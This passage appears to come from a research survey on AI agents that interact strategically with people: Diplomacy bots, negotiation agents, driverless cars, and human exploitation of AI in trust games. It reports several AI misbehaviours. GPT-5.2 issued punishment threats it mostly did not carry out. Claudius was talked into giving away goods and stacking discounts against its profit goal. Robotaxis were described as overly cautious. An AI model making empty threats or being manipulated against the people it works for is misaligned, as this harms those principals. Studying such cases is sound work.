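A designer can instead use the rule as a starting point and test several weights around it. Shapira and Azaria describe an earlier advice-giving agent whose weight was set by simulating people's responses. People tended to ignore advice from a selfish agent, so giving their preferences some weight made the advice more effective. Simulation relies on the same human model whose errors the weight is meant to offset, so the final choice needs a trial with real people.

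Such a trial also shows when a weight is wrong. If the agent earns much less than predicted and people refuse to help, $\beta$ is probably too high. If the agent keeps waiting and fails to finish its own task, $\beta$ is too low.

Azaria also suggests that an agent could take turns, favouring its own payoff in one phase and the person's in the next. The agent would need a way to tell the person which phase it is in. Two drivers who met on the narrow road every day and took turns would each average 60 points, compared with 40 in the mixed equilibrium. Azaria adds that even in the phase that favours the person, the agent shouldn't ignore its own payoff entirely, because it might then accept a huge loss.

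### Diplomacy

Researchers have studied partly shared goals on a much larger scale in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. If nobody does, a common scoring system gives each player the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. A player with ten centres, facing six players with four each, scores 51%.

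In Diplomacy, the seven players' scores always add up to 100%, but any two players can both gain at the expense of the others. In practice, players need allies to make much progress, but every alliance is temporary because only one player can win outright. The research described here uses the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves, for instance by ordering an army to support a neighbour's attack.

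Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, the players' goals are fully opposed, so the usual justification for self-play applies. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand as often as they liked. It scored 87% on average, or 78% after a correction for luck. Like KataGo, it still had weaknesses, and an opponent trained specifically against it won about 90% of the time.

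In the seven-player game, an agent as good as the others should score 14.3% on average, but DORA and SearchBot both scored less among players with different habits. One copy of DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, which had learned from human games. One copy of SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA.

Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of a supporting order, which works only if it exactly matches the attack it supports, so allies have to agree on which unit attacks and which one helps. DORA had learned conventions that people don't share, as the self-play agents did in Overcooked. Two separately trained versions of DORA were also incompatible, and each scored only 3% to 8% when it played alone against six copies of the other. In Diplomacy, a misunderstanding can also turn an ally into an enemy.

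SearchBot avoided this by starting from human play. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained a network to imitate people in 46,148 online games. On each turn, SearchBot searched for an equilibrium among the network's most probable moves, assuming everyone would play like the network afterwards. It scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website and ranked 17th of 901 players.

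### Penalising distance from human play

Improving on human play through further self-play carries a risk, because the agent can drift away from human conventions as it trains. Bakhtin and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by building on an earlier method that penalises a policy for differing from human play. Let $\tau_i$ be a policy that imitates how people play in player $i$'s position. Player $i$ then maximises

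$$\tilde u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}.$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies and $u_i$ is player $i$'s own score. The second term, called the KL divergence, is 0 if the policy matches human play exactly and grows as the policy favours moves that people rarely make. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $Q(a)$ is the expected score from move $a$ against the other players' current policies, the best policy is

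$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the unusual move would raise the expected score by 2 percentage points. The policy chooses the unusual move 12% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$, 45% of the time with $\lambda = 0.01$, and almost always with $\lambda = 0.0001$. The penalty therefore lets the agent depart from human habits only when there is enough to gain.

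The resulting agent, Diplodocus, assumes that the strength of the penalty varies among players. To predict other players' moves, it samples values of $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1, which represent people who follow common habits to different degrees. It chooses its own moves using the lowest value, except on the first turn, when it keeps closer to human openings. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that modelling others this way is better than responding to pure imitations of people, because real people are less likely than an imitation to make a terrible move.

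Unlike an agent with the weighted objective, Diplodocus places no value on anyone else's score and cooperates only when that helps it win. But its human model does include a goal for each person, which is also to score well.

### The 200-game tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people. The people knew one player was an agent but not which one. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than by results, to discourage collusion.

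| Player | Games | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Best-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| Best response to imitated people | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranks come from a rating system that also accounts for opponents' strength, and the ± figures are standard errors. The two versions of Diplodocus differ in their training penalties, which were stronger for Diplodocus-High.

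The tournament clearly separates DORA from the agents that used human data. Its margin of error is too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or that the penalty works better than a simple best response to imitated people. The evidence for the penalty is stronger in games among agents, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and the best-response agent scored 18%, each with a standard error of 1 point.

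Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. All chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One expert preferred Diplodocus-Low as a partner and described Diplodocus-High as "very much in it for itself", while another called Diplodocus-Low very weak.

The experts' comments on DORA resemble Azaria's complaint about selfish agents. One wrote that DORA didn't seem to account for vindictiveness, and another that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. The best-response agent instead signalled friendship to nearly everyone while remaining ready to attack, so its signals meant little.

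### Bargaining with people

In a negotiation, both parties want a deal but disagree about its terms. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls by exchanging written messages. The items are worth different amounts to the two players, each of whom can score up to 10 points. If they don't reach a deal, both get nothing.

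The standard way to train a negotiating agent is to build a simulated person from recorded negotiations and reward the agent for the points it scores with that partner. Chawla and colleagues used 5,808 recorded dialogues, nearly 80% of which ended in a deal, so their simulated person learned to agree to almost anything. In one example, it accepted a deal that gave it nothing and the agent 8 points. An agent trained with such a partner doesn't learn to compromise, so real people walk away from negotiations with it.

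The researchers tried two remedies. One was to give the agent a fairer payoff, adapted from economics:

$$U_A = x_A - 0.75\,|x_A - x_H|$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_H$ are the agent's and the person's points. When the agent is ahead, this equals $0.25x_A + 0.75x_H$, which is the weighted objective with $\beta = 0.25$, so an agent that is fair in this sense would give up some of its own points to increase the person's. When the agent is behind, the objective becomes $1.75x_A - 0.75x_H$, and the agent would give up some of its own points to reduce the person's lead.

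The other remedy was to keep the selfish payoff but train the agent with a more stubborn partner. A training dialogue that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, and both sides got nothing. Each agent then bargained with about 100 people.

| Agent's payoff | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Simulated person | 5.58 | 4.70 | 20% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24% |
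| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 10% |
| Fair | Simulated person | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5% |

Selfish and fair agents did not differ significantly in the total points they earned. Selfish agents earned more per completed deal (6.8 points, against 6.3 for fair agents), but lost this advantage when people walked away without a deal. People earned more with fair agents.

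The selfish agent trained with a selfish partner did about as well as the fair agents, and the people who bargained with it scored the highest. It learned from failed negotiations to make concessions and look for trades that suited both sides. In one conversation, the person valued only the book and the agent valued mainly the ball. They agreed on a division worth 10 points to her and 7 to the agent.

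This result suggests that the weighted objective partly makes up for a poor human model. If the model accounts for people refusing bad offers, even a selfish agent benefits from being considerate. That fits Shapira and Azaria's claim that a more accurate model allows a more selfish agent. But people were clearly more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them better. Each person bargained only once, and in repeated dealings those feelings might also affect how many points the agent earns.

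### Estimating how much drivers care about others

The weighted objective can also describe people. Researchers who study driving often use social value orientation, a measure from psychology, which expresses the weight a person gives to others as an angle $\theta$:

$$\cos\theta\; u_{\text{self}} + \sin\theta\; u_{\text{other}}$$

An angle of 0° means a driver cares only about herself, 45° that she weighs both payoffs equally, and 90° that she cares only about the other party. Shapira and Azaria's $\beta$ of 0.13 corresponds to 81.5°. A negative angle means she wants the other party to do badly, which no $\beta$ between 0 and 1 can represent.

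*SocialTraj* (2025) describes a system that estimates each vehicle's angle from its past interactions and uses it to predict where the vehicle will go. Other researchers assign the angles instead of estimating them. For example, *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models congestion at a bottleneck with simulated drivers who weigh their own delay against the delay they cause to everyone else.

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated the angles moment by moment. They had 96 people play 3,456 rounds of a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Players lost points for changing speed and gained 50 for passing first. If they collided, both scores were erased, and the vehicle lost a further 100 points and the pedestrian 150.

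In the smoothest encounters, the two players' angles quickly added up to about 90°, because one player went ahead while the other gave way. The sum stayed below 90° in collisions, where neither player yielded. It rises above 90° when both hold back. The best weight for an agent therefore depends on the other party's weight. Two cars with a $\beta$ of 0.13 would have a sum of 163°. On a single-track road, they might both pull over, both return to the road and meet again. Shapira and Azaria (2021) mention this problem.

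Yang and colleagues combined this idea with two others: make the outcome predictable early, and let the party with the better position or speed go first. They wrote all three into instructions for language models. Without these instructions, three of the five models they tested had a higher predicted risk of collision than people did, without passing first more often. Telling the models to put safety first made them overly cautious. With instructions containing all three ideas, the same three models had a lower collision risk than people and passed first about as often.

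The researchers then trained small, fast models to follow the same principles and had them play with people in real time. Their total score was nearly four times that of a baseline strategy and 43% higher than that of two people playing together. Those figures reflect all three principles, not the social weights alone.

These angles are ambiguous, like other payoffs inferred from behaviour. A pedestrian who lets a car pass may be generous, or she may just see that the car is closer. In many of Yang and colleagues' encounters, both players sped up at first and then one gave way, so a player's angle can change within seconds. A designer who treats it as a fixed trait could predict the next encounter badly.

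*SocialDriveGen* (2025) raises two further objections. A single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one who cares little about anyone, including herself. It also usually applies to the other driver's whole payoff, which includes reaching a destination she doesn't know. She can take into account only the parts she can guess, which are the other driver's safety and comfort. An autonomous car that weighs other people's payoffs has the same problem.

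### Does modelling goals save data?

These studies are also relevant to Azaria's claim that designers need more data when they leave out people's goals. The studies differ in the human records they used and in what the designer had to know about payoffs.

| Method | Human records | Payoffs the designer had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted objective on the road | Some of the games played by 470 people | Both players', in the same unit |
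| DORA | None | Every player's score |
| SearchBot | 46,148 games | Every player's score |
| Negotiation agents | 5,808 dialogues | Both players' points |
| Driving principles | 3,456 encounters | Both players' points |

These numbers can't settle the question because Diplomacy is much harder than a twelve-square grid. DORA also shows that perfect information about everyone's goals isn't enough. It was trained with each player's exact scoring but no records of human play, so it learned the wrong conventions.

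Comparisons within a single study are more informative. On the single-track road, the selfish planner and the weighted planner used the same human model, and the weighted one scored 21 points more, so adding the person's payoff improved the score without more data. In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues report earlier findings that combining imitation with a search for high scores predicts people's moves at least as well as imitation alone, and plays much better. Neither result shows how many records a designer could do without.

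Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, give a theoretical account of how much data an agent needs to learn to cooperate in repeated two-player games. An agent that knows nothing about its partners has to imitate what people do after every possible history of play. If each player has two actions, ten rounds have about a million possible histories. The agent needs much less data if it can assume that people look after their own interests and usually cooperate well with one another. In that case, it imitates people only for the opening rounds, then commits to a policy that makes continued cooperation worthwhile for its partner. If three opening rounds are enough, it has only 64 histories to learn.

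Even then, an agent needs some records, because people may begin with an arbitrary signal, like a handshake, and an agent that has never seen it can fail however rational everyone is. Loftin and colleagues also assume that each recorded game is labelled with both players' payoffs. Their result therefore supports Azaria's claim when the goals behind the records are known. Records of real traffic have no such labels, so a designer would have to get the payoffs from further data or by asking the drivers.

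## What people do once they know how the agent behaves

A fixed model of human behaviour leaves out how people adapt to the agent. On the narrow road, Karpus and colleagues set the agent to yield 69% of the time. Of the people who faced it, 70% expected it to yield and 56% yielded themselves. They might have acted quite differently towards a car they knew would always yield or never yield.

### Three responses to a known policy

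Let $\hat\pi_H$ be the fixed model and $\pi_H(\pi_A)$ the policy that people adopt once they know the agent's policy. The planner chooses the policy with the highest $U_A(\pi_A, \hat\pi_H)$, but the agent then earns $U_A(\pi_A, \pi_H(\pi_A))$. People can learn to work with the agent, exploit it or retaliate against it. The table shows what each response is worth on the narrow road, and what returning a favour is worth.

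| Agent's known policy | Person's response | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pushes | Learns to give way | 100 | 20 |
| Always pushes | Retaliates by pushing back | 0 | 0 |
| Always yields | Returns the favour | 70 | 70 |
| Always yields | Takes advantage by pushing | 20 | 100 |

Pushing scored 56 points and yielding 48 under the fixed model, but the real averages depend on how many people respond in each way. If a share $r$ of people retaliate against the pushy agent and the rest give way, it scores $100(1-r)$. If a share $e$ take advantage of the yielding agent and the rest reciprocate, it scores $70-50e$. Pushing therefore scores higher only if $r < 0.3 + 0.5e$. For example, if 40% of people would exploit a car that always yields, pushing scores higher as long as fewer than half would retaliate. Records of people facing a car that sometimes yielded don't show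 either $r$ or $e$.

Giving way to a pushy car and pushing past a polite one are both best responses. A person who pushes back against a pushy car loses 20 points, so this isn't a best response in a single meeting, though it may benefit her later if it makes the agent change. A designer who assumes that people only maximise their own points will therefore expect them to exploit a polite car, but won't expect them to retaliate against a pushy one.

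People learned to work around self-play agents in Overcooked, and many refused to help selfish agents in the cleaning game, possibly as revenge. The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from simpler games that people play only once.

### Exploitation or mistrust

Karpus and colleagues wanted to know why people cooperate less with machines than with each other. People may expect a machine to be selfish, or they may take advantage of a machine they expect to cooperate.

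Almost 2,000 people from an online labour market took part in the nine experiments. Each played one game once, for real money, against either another person or an AI agent. In the first four experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason much as people do. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

In the trust game, the first mover can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate and let the second mover decide. The second mover can then take 100 points and leave the first with nothing, or cooperate so that both get 70.

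In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (not cooperate). They get 70 each if both cooperate and 30 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 100 and the other gets nothing. The researchers also used the Stag Hunt and the narrow-road game, Chicken, where cooperating means yielding.

The table shows how often people cooperated and how often they expected their partner to.

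| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first mover | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second mover | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. The strongest evidence against mistrust as the explanation comes from the second movers, two thirds of whom took the AI's points even though they already knew it had cooperated.

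The results in Chicken also count against mistrust as the explanation. Someone who expects the other driver to push ahead should yield, so mistrust would have made people yield to the AI more often than to a person, but they yielded less often. In the Stag Hunt, a player who cooperates alone gets nothing, so mistrust should have reduced cooperation, but cooperation did not fall significantly. The Stag Hunt results also make it unlikely that people mainly wanted to beat a machine. A player who defected against a cooperative AI would have finished ahead of it, but with 50 points instead of 100, and few people did this.

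The evidence for a gap is much stronger in the trust game than in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. For the latter two, Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would put both results just outside the usual 5% threshold. In four follow-up experiments, the researchers described the AI differently, in some cases as earning money for an institution. Participants again exploited it in the trust game. In Chicken, participants cooperated more than before, which the researchers attribute partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

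The ninth experiment tested how people treat a partner who has been kind to them. The first mover could pass the decision to the second, who could pass it back but could not gain by doing so. The first mover then chose between taking all the money and splitting it equally. Only about 50 people in each group reached this last choice. Of these, 43% of those paired with a person split the money, compared with 22% of those paired with an AI.

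In the trust game, an agent that relied on records of people dealing with each other would expect, as first mover, to earn 70 points 75% of the time, or 53 on average. It would instead earn 24, less than the 30 it could have had by not cooperating. Azaria warned about this overestimation. If the agent then learned from its own experience, it would stop cooperating, and the minority who would have treated it fairly would lose too.

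### The same games in Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They translated the original instructions and compared their results with the earlier American results.

| Choice | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI | US, with a person | US, with an AI |
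|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second mover cooperates | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, player cooperates | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Neither gap in Japan was statistically significant, but exploitation may still occur there, because the researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed. There is better evidence that Japan differs from the United States, at least for the trust game, where Japanese second movers cooperated with the AI significantly more often than American ones. For the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries' gaps could easily be due to chance.

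Guilt may explain part of the difference. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and Americans at 0.7. Japanese players felt about as guilty after exploiting an AI as after exploiting a person. But the study measured guilt after the choice, so it can't show that guilt caused anyone to cooperate. The two groups also differ in language and economic conditions, so "culture" here means little more than country of residence.

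In the trust game, an agent that stops earns 30 points. If it cooperates first, it earns an average of 39 with Japanese second movers but less than 30 with American ones. An agent that relies on a model of people from one country can therefore choose the wrong policy in another, even when the payoffs and instructions are the same.

### Repeated games with a chatbot

In these one-off games, the players couldn't talk, and the AI couldn't respond to being exploited. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) changed both conditions in *Playing Against the Machine*, in which 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma at laboratories in Lancaster and Birmingham. In each round, each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds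 on average.

Each person played seven of these games. Most played against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and knew they were playing an AI. The model started each game with no memory of the previous ones.

| Partner | Chat | People | How often they cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
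| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

A single chat produced almost all of the increase. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In the last three games, the difference fell to 3 points, which is compatible with a range from about 7 points less cooperation with the AI to 13 points more.

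The experiment didn't include pairs of people who couldn't chat, so it can't show whether chat removed a tendency to exploit the AI more than other people. The groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster and the other two played in Birmingham, so both main comparisons could partly reflect differences between the laboratories. Anwar and Georgalos expect this to matter little because the laboratories draw on similar students and used the same software. Earlier studies of people playing each other also found that chat produced increases of around 50 points, so the location is unlikely to explain a jump of 35.

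People also seemed to follow different strategies with the two kinds of partner. The researchers estimate that when there was chat before every round, 40% of people playing another person used tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. With the AI, the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally. These estimates are uncertain because the strategies differ only after someone has defected, and fewer than one in six rounds with the AI came after a defection.

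### Repetition, talk and punishment

A selfish player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma should always defect. If the game may continue, defecting can cost more than it gains. Suppose a player's partner will never cooperate again after one defection. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, defecting gains 7 points at once and loses 13 in each later round. If $\delta$ is the probability that the game continues after each round, cooperating is worthwhile when

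$$7 \le 13 \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge 0.35.$$

At $\delta = 0.8$, the expected loss is 52 points.

People do respond to this incentive. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. But repetition alone doesn't make people treat a machine like a person. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played three games of 50 rounds without chat. Their opponent was always GPT-4 Turbo, but the researchers introduced it as a person, a rule-based program or a language model. The label affected how often people cooperated.

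Punishment didn't prevent exploitation in the GPT-5.2 experiment either. Without chat, the model almost always cooperated in the first round and usually copied the person's previous move after that. Even so, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person defected first in nearly all of those. The model then defected for an average of 2.4 rounds, and in about six in ten cases it kept defecting until the game ended.

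A person who always defects against a tit-for-tat opponent earns less than one who always cooperates. Defecting earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later one, or 105 over an average game, while cooperating earns 150. People apparently learned some of this from experience. Mutual cooperation rose from 34% of rounds in the first three games without chat to 52% in the last three.

Talk worked faster, with around 90% of people cooperating in the first round of a game, compared with 58% without chat. The model could not yet have punished anyone in that game, but it typically wrote that it would cooperate as long as the other player did, and its messages often included a warning of punishment. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of announcing a punishment.

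Anwar and Georgalos also report that players almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. They describe this as human behaviour, but the count combines messages from people and from the AI. It comes from the games with chat before every round, where people made only about 14 of the 108 threats, so most of the empty threats must have come from GPT-5.2.

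An agent can also punish too readily. In *Outraged AI* (2025), four language models punished unfair splits of money more often than people did, and the cost of punishing deterred them less. People punished more as the split became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment rate jumped as soon as the split went from 15–15 to 16–14. An agent that reacts this strongly could turn a person's small mistake into a lasting conflict.

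The results of the American trust game and the GPT-5.2 experiment are compatible. People exploited an AI that they met once, without communicating, and that could not respond, but they mostly cooperated with one that had stated a rule and would meet them again in the next round. The studies also differ in their participants and in the size of the temptation, so it isn't yet clear how much each factor contributes. A pedestrian's encounter with a driverless car looks more like the trust game because she is unlikely to meet the same car again, though what she learns about one car applies to every other car with the same software.

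### Drivers around driverless cars

Evidence from real roads is less direct than that from these games. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers described driverless taxis as overly cautious and said that other vehicles cut the taxis off. One said that drivers in Wuhan don't necessarily yield, so the car kept braking hard when others changed lanes or overtook. Another recalled a car that kept letting others go and stood still for more than 30 minutes. These impressions don't show whether the other drivers had recognised the car as driverless or would have cut off anyone who left a gap.

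Karpus and colleagues also cite a Chinese study in which people considered it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle than one with a human driver. The study measured attitudes, which people may not act on.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes that the driverless taxi company Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, and only six happened while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle.

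In those six crashes, the driver behind may have expected the Waymo to keep going. If so, the drivers hadn't learned how the car behaves and weren't exploiting it. Waymo's caution doesn't seem to cause more crashes overall. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police.

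Crash figures can't show how often people deliberately test or block a driverless car, because a successful test usually ends with the car braking and nobody hurt. To measure this, researchers would have to compare how often people step or pull out in front of driverless cars and ordinary cars in the same places. They could repeat the comparison after an operator changed how its cars drive, to see whether the change had worked.

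### Customers and shop-running agents

Customers' attempts to exploit AI shopkeepers are better documented. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a version of the language model Claude, which they called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told it to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic staff, through Anthropic's messaging system.

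According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, customers talked Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to get their own quotes lowered. It also gave away some items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned a 25% staff discount when about 99% of customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and said it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

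Bargaining was only one reason the shop lost money. Its value fell most sharply after it bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss, having quoted prices without checking costs. Customers could also help the shop. One suggested taking advance orders for unusual items, which Claudius turned into a service. Another offered $100 for drinks that cost $15 online, but Claudius failed to take up the offer.

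These stories from the first month don't show what share of customers tried to exploit the shop, or how many would have tried the same with a human shopkeeper. The staff were also unusual customers, because they enjoyed finding the agent's weaknesses. A designer who assumed they only wanted cheap snacks would have left that enjoyment out of their payoff.

A follow-up report with the same main title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models. The operators let Claudius see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. They also had it check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second AI agent acted as its manager and had to approve financial decisions. The report gives these changes after the manager arrived:

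| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The manager thus closed one route to free goods but widened two others. It turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. The business improved, and weeks with a loss became rare, but Anthropic suspects that this may have happened despite the manager. It attributes more of the improvement to the checks on prices and delivery times. Staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which may explain some of the fall in discounts.

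Staff kept up other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a certain name for the manager. Claudius believed this and, in the confusion that followed, announced that a member of staff was the new chief executive. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

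Anthropic believes that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led Claudius to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. In effect, it treated customers as its principals when they were counterparties. The shop also shows that conversation and repeated contact alone don't prevent exploitation. Customers could talk Claudius into changing the price, and someone who had misled it could try again. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, by contrast, talking couldn't change the payoffs, and a person who broke an agreement lost points in the next round.

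Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. In April 2026, Luna, the AI running a San Francisco store, refused to give a reporter a discount on a candle (NBC News, 2026). That was a single request, and refusing discounts doesn't guarantee a profit. By September, a Slashdot headline described the city's AI-run store as having no customers and losing money fast.

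## Designing for people who respond strategically

A planner that uses a fixed model of humans tends to overestimate how well its policies will perform, because people adapt to the agent for their own benefit, often at its expense. The planner adds to the error by choosing the policy that scores highest under the model, since the model often overestimates that policy's performance.

The designer really wants to solve

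$$\max_{\pi_A}\ U_A\big(\pi_A, \pi_H(\pi_A)\big),$$

where $\pi_H(\pi_A)$ is what people do once they know the agent's policy. The available remedies differ mainly in what they assume about this response.

### Committing to a policy

The simplest assumption is that people learn the agent's policy and then do whatever is best for themselves. Game theorists call this a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. The agent is the leader and takes $\pi_H(\pi_A)$ to be the person's best response.

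On the narrow road, if the person chooses her best response, the agent gets 20 by always yielding and 100 by always pushing, so an agent that commits first will commit to pushing. But if she doesn't know about the commitment, or refuses to give in to it, the agent gets 0, and on a real road the two cars might crash.

The agent could also make a milder commitment, to push with probability $p$. She then earns $70 - 50p$ by yielding and $100 - 100p$ by pushing, so yielding is better for her once $p$ exceeds 0.6. If the agent pushes 61% of the time and she yields, it earns about 88 and she earns about 40, rather than the 20 she would get if it always pushed. But she can recognise a car that always pushes after a few meetings, whereas she would need more than a hundred to tell pushing 61% of the time from pushing 50%.

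Azaria compares a committed agent to a train. People stay off railway tracks because they know a train can't stop suddenly, so it is up to them to avoid a collision. He calls the train's advantage "the power of stupidity" but rejects it for driverless cars, which can't be allowed to hit an impaired child or get into a fatal crash because another driver made a mistake.

A safety filter that stops an autonomous car before a collision also prevents it from credibly threatening to keep going, because a driver who knows about the filter can push ahead of the car. The car can still commit to policies that don't rely on a threat, such as always signalling early or following the same right-of-way rule.

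Researchers in autonomous driving use the leader-follower model for single manoeuvres. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) contrasts it with "predict then plan", in which the car fixes its prediction of the other driver before choosing its own actions. A merging car that plans this way can't consider that the other driver might slow down if it edged over. A leader-follower planner predicts how the other driver would respond to each manoeuvre it considers. This requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, which *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes as computationally challenging in real time.

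The other driver may also stop responding as predicted. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), people shared a simulated road with a leader-follower car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants chose whether to yield or pass, and another 10 people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. People often yielded at first, but by the end the online participants passed the car significantly more often and the drivers got significantly further along the road. The drivers had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so better driving skills probably don't explain the change.

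The car's objective in this experiment was to slow people down, while they earned points for making progress, so they had an incentive to find a way around it. A car whose policy also benefited them might have kept its influence for longer.

### Cooperating on condition

An agent that meets the same person repeatedly can commit to a rule instead of a single action. For example, it can cooperate until she defects and then never cooperate again.

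In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, let $T$ be the payoff for defecting against someone who cooperates, $R$ each player's payoff if both cooperate, and $P$ each player's payoff if both defect, with $T > R > P$. After each round, the game continues with probability $\delta$. A person who always cooperates with this agent can expect a total of

$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}.$$

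If she defects at once, she gets $T$ in the first round and at most $P$ in each later one:

$$T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}.$$

Cooperating is at least as good for her when $R \ge (1-\delta)T + \delta P$, which rearranges to

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

The payoffs in the GPT-5.2 experiment, $T = 37$, $R = 30$ and $P = 17$, again give a threshold of 0.35.

On the narrow road, the agent can threaten to push in every later meeting. The person's best response would then be to yield each time and get 20 points, so 20 replaces $P$. With $T = 100$ and $R = 70$, she should cooperate if the chance of another meeting is at least $30/80$, or 37.5%. Neighbours who share a lane would meet this condition, but strangers would meet it only if cars shared a record of the drivers who had pushed past them.

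Under permanent punishment, a person who defects by mistake in 5% of rounds has a 40% chance of ending cooperation for good within ten rounds. With the GPT-5.2 payoffs, one round of punishment is enough to deter defection. Defecting gains her 7 points, but she then faces an 80% chance of losing 13, an expected loss of 10.4.

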